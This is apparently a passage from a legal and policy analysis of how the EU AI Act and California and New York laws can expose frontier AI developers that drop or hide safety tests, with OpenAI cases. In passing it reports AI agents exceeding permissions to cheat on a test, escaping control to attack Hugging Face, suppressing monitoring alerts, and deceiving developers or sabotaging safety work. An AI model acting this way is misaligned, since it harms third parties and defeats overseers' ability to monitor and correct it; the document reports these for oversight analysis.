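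The rate roughly doubled when the number of intervening tasks doubled, and the longest chain had twelve tasks. An always-on assistant could complete far more than that in a week. The published tests don't show whether the rate would level off or keep rising over longer chains, which is a gap in the conditions of use they covered. Readers can see this gap only because OpenAI published the chain lengths, which a one-line summary would probably have left out.

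For dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reused Astra's results on biology, chemistry and hacking. This is reasonable if the new product does not make the model more capable, and OpenAI has some evidence for that. Its experts had already tested Astra's hacking over long periods with up to 64 helper agents, and Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a web browser that lacked some security protections. Long-running work had therefore been tested before Dots. But the appendix refers readers to Astra's ratings without explaining why they still apply to a product designed to work for longer.

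### Changes after publication

Developers can revise an online system card after a model's release, and OpenAI keeps a changelog for the Astra card. On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added warnings about the limits of its alignment tests, including that finding no failures in testing does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. The same day, it removed a chart comparing measurements of how often models reason about their own grading, saying it wanted to reduce confusion. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests that it had originally configured incorrectly.

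OpenAI also reran five of its alignment tests in slightly updated versions and published both sets of results. In one test, the model can cheat by attacking a system it has no permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4 per cent of cases in the original version and attempted one in 59.6 per cent in the updated version. The difference is small and does not change OpenAI's conclusion, but anyone comparing models needs to know which version produced each score.

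The state laws require developers to justify material changes to their frameworks but not to their transparency reports, so a developer that removes an unflattering result from its card may not have to disclose the removal, even though it could make the remaining text misleading. OpenAI's changelog is therefore useful, although it describes the deleted chart without reproducing it.

### Reviews by outsiders

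Independent reviewers can compare developers, but they too rely mainly on what developers publish. The review CSET cited, for example, counted the firms that reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities, so a firm that tested in private would score as badly as one that did not test.

Opinion pieces can pick up differences that a count misses. The blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT-5.6* that the GPT-5.6 card was a light read by his standards and lacked many things found in Anthropic's cards. This is one commentator's judgement and not a systematic comparison, but it suggests that readers could find omissions by comparing two developers' cards and asking why a test appears in only one.

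Outside evaluators can sometimes check a company's account against their own records. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, SecureBio tested the model with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, and published the findings in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Readers could find a poor result in such a report even if the company's card left it out. This works only for tests the evaluator had the time and access to run, and only if its agreement with the company allows it to publish.

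## Who can detect and penalise an omission

A careful reader can notice that a test is missing from a system card, and an outside evaluator can sometimes publish a result that the company left out, but neither can make the company explain the omission. The European Commission can, and the attorneys general of California and New York can with more effort. These authorities differ most in their powers to detect omissions.

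### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the documentation it must keep and any other information needed to check compliance, without first accusing the provider of anything. An official reading the Model Report of the invented company with nine planned tests could ask which biological evaluations the company had scheduled, which it finished and why it dropped the rest.

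The Commission can also fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Even if the company was entitled to leave the cancelled volunteer study out of its Model Report, it could not omit it when asked directly. A well-targeted question is therefore the best way for any of the three authorities to find a dropped test.

If the documents do not settle the matter, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the member states' representatives on the AI Board. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The AI Office could therefore run a test the company had skipped, although a study with volunteers takes a long time to organise. The result would show what the model can do, but not whether the company was careless in releasing it.

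Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 caps fines for intentional or negligent breaches at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. A start-up with almost no sales could in principle face a fine of €15 million.

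Others can prompt the Commission to act. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and companies that build a model into their own products can complain about its provider. These companies are well placed to notice a weakness that the provider's tests missed, but they would rarely know which tests the provider had cancelled.

The Commission has had the power to request information from model providers and fine them only since 2 August 2026. It does not have to publish its requests, so outsiders may not know how many it has sent or whether any asked about testing. As of mid-November 2026, no fine against a model provider appears to be public. A fine so soon would be surprising, because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response.

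Omissions are harder to pursue for models released before August 2025, because until August 2027 a provider asked about their testing could answer that its documentation is not yet due.

### What the attorneys general can do

The attorneys general of California and New York can each seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report a safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The bill printed by the New York State Senate sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

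| | European Commission | California attorney general | New York attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting test records | Request for information | Subpoena during an investigation | Subpoena during an investigation |
| Testing the model | Yes | No express power in SB 53 | No express power in the RAISE Act |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
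| Taking a model off the market | Yes | Not under SB 53 | Not under the penalty section |
| Who can face the penalty | Any provider of a general-purpose model | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |

Ten violations could cost a company $10 million in California and $28 million in New York. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, even the larger sum is less than 0.3 per cent of that revenue. The penalties are more serious for a company just above the $500 million threshold. A public finding that a company misreported its safety testing might also cost it more in lost customers than the penalty.

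Neither law specifies how to count violations. If a transparency report leaves out the results of three assessments, the state could claim three violations, but the company could argue that it committed only one, by failing to publish a compliant document. The company's reading fits the wording better, because the penalty applies to the document. A company that repeats a misleading sentence in a system card, a blog post and an interview has a weaker case for a single violation, because each is a separate statement.

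Omissions are harder to detect than to penalise. Neither California's nor New York's law provides for officials to routinely check transparency reports against raw test records. California's Office of Emergency Services and the New York office receive summaries of internal-use assessments, and the public report is also a summary. An attorney general would need a subpoena to see the scores, and would usually need a complaint, an incident or a leak to have reason to send one. Illinois's audits will give an outside auditor access to the company's files from 2028, but the auditor will not work for the state.

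Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through official channels in both states. Neither law creates a similar channel for reporting a missing test, so a researcher who noticed an omission would have to use the attorney general's ordinary complaints process.

### Duties without a penalty

Some duties in the state laws also apply to smaller frontier developers, which must publish the basic notice, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a small company with a very capable model could falsely tell the public that it had tested thoroughly for weapons risks and face no penalty under either law.

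New York's act doesn't provide for enforcing its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk against smaller developers, but it probably does against large ones. The penalty for large developers covers any statement "in violation of subdivision four", and that subdivision bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk as well as about compliance with the framework. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) instead reads the act as providing no enforcement of the catastrophic-risk ban against any developer.

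Older laws may fill part of the gap. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the state's Unfair Competition Law as protecting residents against "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices. Courts have long let plaintiffs base an "unlawful" claim on a violation of another statute, so the attorney general could argue that a small developer's breach of SB 53 is an unlawful business practice. The developer would reply that the legislature chose to spare small companies from penalties. New York's attorney general can similarly sue over repeated illegal or fraudulent business conduct, and the RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law.

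Private citizens have fewer ways to penalise an omission. New York's act expressly creates no private right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. A customer who lost money might still sue under general consumer law by showing that a false claim about testing misled them. Few people could show that, because the dangers missed by skipping a weapons test usually fall on people who aren't the company's customers.

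The state laws also leave out older models, because a transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. A developer that releases a model in New York in December 2026 owes no report on it under the RAISE Act unless the developer later modifies it substantially. The developer's framework must cover that model from January 2027, but readers may have no report to compare with the framework.

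### Registration in New York

Only New York requires large developers to register. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its pro rata share of the office's costs. Developers therefore fund the law's supervision, which they do not do under California's law.

A company that fails to file, or files false information and does not correct it, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. The office can impose the penalty itself after notice and a hearing. A year of violations would cost a developer $365,000, plus any unpaid costs. Large companies could easily afford this, but the rule is written as a prohibition on operating, and the attorney general might ask a court to enforce it as one.

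As the act stands, the filing does not have to cover testing. It must name three contacts who handle questions from the office and other public bodies, so an official would know whom to ask about a missing test. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it or has done so in the previous five years.

The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. Outsiders cannot easily tell which models the law covers, so the list could help expose a developer that has not filed at all. If a well-known company with large revenue is missing, journalists and the office can ask it why.

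### Employees who know what was dropped

The people most likely to know about a cancelled test work for the company that cancelled it. SB 53 added protections to California's Labor Code for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which should include most people who plan or run tests for catastrophic risk. Contractors and outside red-teamers are not employees in the ordinary sense, and a communications officer who drafts the system card would probably not qualify either.

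A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee, or use a contract to silence one, for telling any of these people about a problem:

- the attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- someone with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it.

Journalists are not on the list. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

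These rules would protect some disclosures at the invented company better than others. A scientist who reported that the company had hidden a score from its transparency report would have strong protection, because she would be describing a probable violation. One who reported the dropped volunteer study would have weaker protection, because the company's framework never promised the study. She would have to argue that releasing the model was itself a specific and substantial danger, but without the study the company does not know whether the model is dangerous. Her protection would be stronger if the published summary also claimed that the model gave novices no meaningful help, since she could then report a misleading statement.

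Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass the reports to their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

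California's general whistleblower law still protects staff outside the covered group when they report a suspected violation of law to a government agency. An engineer who saw the hidden score could rely on it.

The attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports every year from 2027, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53. The individual reports are exempt from the public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The yearly totals could show whether staff are reporting anything, but probably not whether they are reporting skipped tests.

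Davis Polk lists the lack of whistleblower protections in New York's act among its main differences from California's. New York's general labour law partly fills this gap. It protects employees, former employees and some independent contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a suspected violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It may protect a contractor who ran a test better than California's new rules do. In the EU, the general whistleblowing directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

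### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and treated its hacking ability as High under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required any model with that rating to have safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI released the model without these safeguards, which the group said violated the framework.

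OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant for models that combine High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without human direction. It had concluded from tests and the judgement of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

The allegation was about a missing safeguard, but OpenAI's defence depended on testing. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy tests. If OpenAI's reading is right, the lack of a good test affected whether the framework required safeguards. A company should not benefit from this uncertainty, and a better framework would require the safeguards until a reliable test showed that they were unnecessary.

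The Midas Project would have had the stronger reading in court if the framework's text based the rule on hacking ability alone. A company can amend an unclear promise and publish its reasons, but announcing the intended meaning in the system card of the model in question is much less convincing. Still, OpenAI disclosed its interpretation at release, so it would have been hard to accuse the company of hiding anything.

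The attorney general's office did not say publicly whether it was investigating, and the complaint appears to have led to no penalty or official finding. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published to comply with SB 53, dates from May, so a court might first have had to decide which document bound the company in February.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which its agents had got out of control. The caption of the Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. The opening paragraphs do not rely on SB 53 either, though the state could still use a violation of it to show an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition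 Law.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing by promising strict control and constant oversight of experimental models, secure testing environments and robust monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". These claims concern how safely OpenAI ran its tests, whereas an omission under the reporting laws would be a test it dropped or a result it hid.

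In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the court accepts the state's argument about misleading assurances, the ruling would matter for reports on testing coverage, because a company that says it tested a model "under strict controls" could be liable for that statement under a consumer law that long predates SB 53.

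The older laws also suit the state's purposes better. SB 53's transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes that one of the two models in the July test was not public. SB 53 also penalises failing to report a critical safety incident, but the state would have had to show that the attack met the statutory definition. That definition requires death or injury, a realised catastrophic risk, or deception of the developer that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

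The remedies are also wider. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. SB 53's penalty section provides only for money. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation, but courts applying California's consumer laws have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, so the total could be far higher.

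#### How the state learned what it knows

By the state's account, the investigation shows how hard it is to get records from an unwilling company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena in September, although IBTimes UK dates it to October. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

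OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Neither state law would necessarily have required OpenAI to disclose that number. Most of the cases may have been too minor to qualify as critical safety incidents, and a summary of an assessment does not have to give the number of failures that happened during the assessment.

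OpenAI disputes the claim that it is secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

OpenAI has a fair point about incentives, since a rival that published nothing would have given the state less to quote. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosures, including one that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. But the complaint also faults OpenAI for thin answers and asserts that the full extent of its violations is unknown because of its lack of transparency. Companies can't safely conclude from this case that silence is better, but their lawyers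 will probably be more nervous about future system cards.

No court has ruled on any of the state's claims.

### Whether anyone has acted over an unreported test

Other states have also put pressure on OpenAI since the attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that wants the company to account for the breach. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that Alabama asked for the names of everyone at the company who had raised a safety concern.

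Those names could lead investigators to people who objected to a shortened test. They could also discourage staff from objecting in writing, if they expect the state to question them later. That risk would be lower if investigators requested the objections with names removed until they needed a specific person's evidence.

Alabama also defined the incident by reference to OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August and Hugging Face's technical report as it stood on 19 August. Investigators looking for omissions in a system card should likewise refer to the card as it stood on a specific date, since a developer can edit it after release and neither state law expressly requires the developer to keep the earlier version.

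Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, before the attack. The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), accuses the company of hiding serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings. By November, according to the Associated Press, at least eight states were suing over harm from the chatbot. The claim about suppressed warnings is the closest to an accusation of hiding a test result, but Florida's case is about harm to ChatGPT's users, including children, and the announcement's summary of the case doesn't mention any unreported evaluation.

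No publicly known enforcement action in the EU or the United States appears to have been based on a test that a developer skipped, cut short or left out of a report. This is weak evidence that developers are complying, because the laws are new and there would also be no such action if nobody outside the companies could see the omissions.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt the state regimes, meaning pass a law that overrides them, and has considered doing so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which Davis Polk describes as a series of directives, including potential lawsuits against states, aimed at "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws.

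An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The federal government would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or persuade Congress to act. Neither appears to have happened to SB 53 or the RAISE Act by mid-November 2026. Davis Polk noted that the final RAISE Act had moved closer to California's law, which may make the RAISE Act a less obvious target for a federal challenge.

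On 9 September 2026, OpenAI endorsed four California AI safety bills while lobbying for national rules that would exempt start-ups and open-weight models, according to *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026). Nair argues that the company wants to use state laws as the basis for a federal framework that favours established firms. This is a guess about motive, and exempting start-ups would seem to help newcomers. Whatever the motive, a federal law modelled on SB 53 would probably also lack a provision on skipped tests. If it pre-empted state laws as well, New York would be unable to fix the problem by rule.

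A federal act that pre-empted only state laws written specifically for AI would end the requirement to publish transparency reports but might leave California's Unfair Competition Law intact. The state could then still sue over a misleading claim about testing, but developers would no longer have to publish a summary of their testing that could contain one.

Both state laws allow their agencies to let a developer report safety incidents under an equivalent or stricter federal standard. A developer that breaches that standard then also breaches state law. Davis Polk found that no such standard existed. Neither law has a matching provision for testing summaries, so a developer would have to keep publishing those unless Congress overrode the requirement.

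Courts could also strike down the state laws as unconstitutional. xAI has sued to block a different California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels its speech in violation of the First. Sokhansanj warns in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that the same arguments could be used against other AI transparency laws. The case had reached the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court by July 2026, when the Knight Institute filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI systems (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

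The trade-secret argument is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both let a developer redact trade secrets. The free-speech argument would be harder to dismiss if New York adopted a rule making developers explain each cancelled test, because a company could object that the state was forcing it to criticise its own work. The office would be safer requiring plain facts, such as the test's name, the date the company stopped it and the reason recorded at the time, than asking the company to judge whether its testing was adequate.
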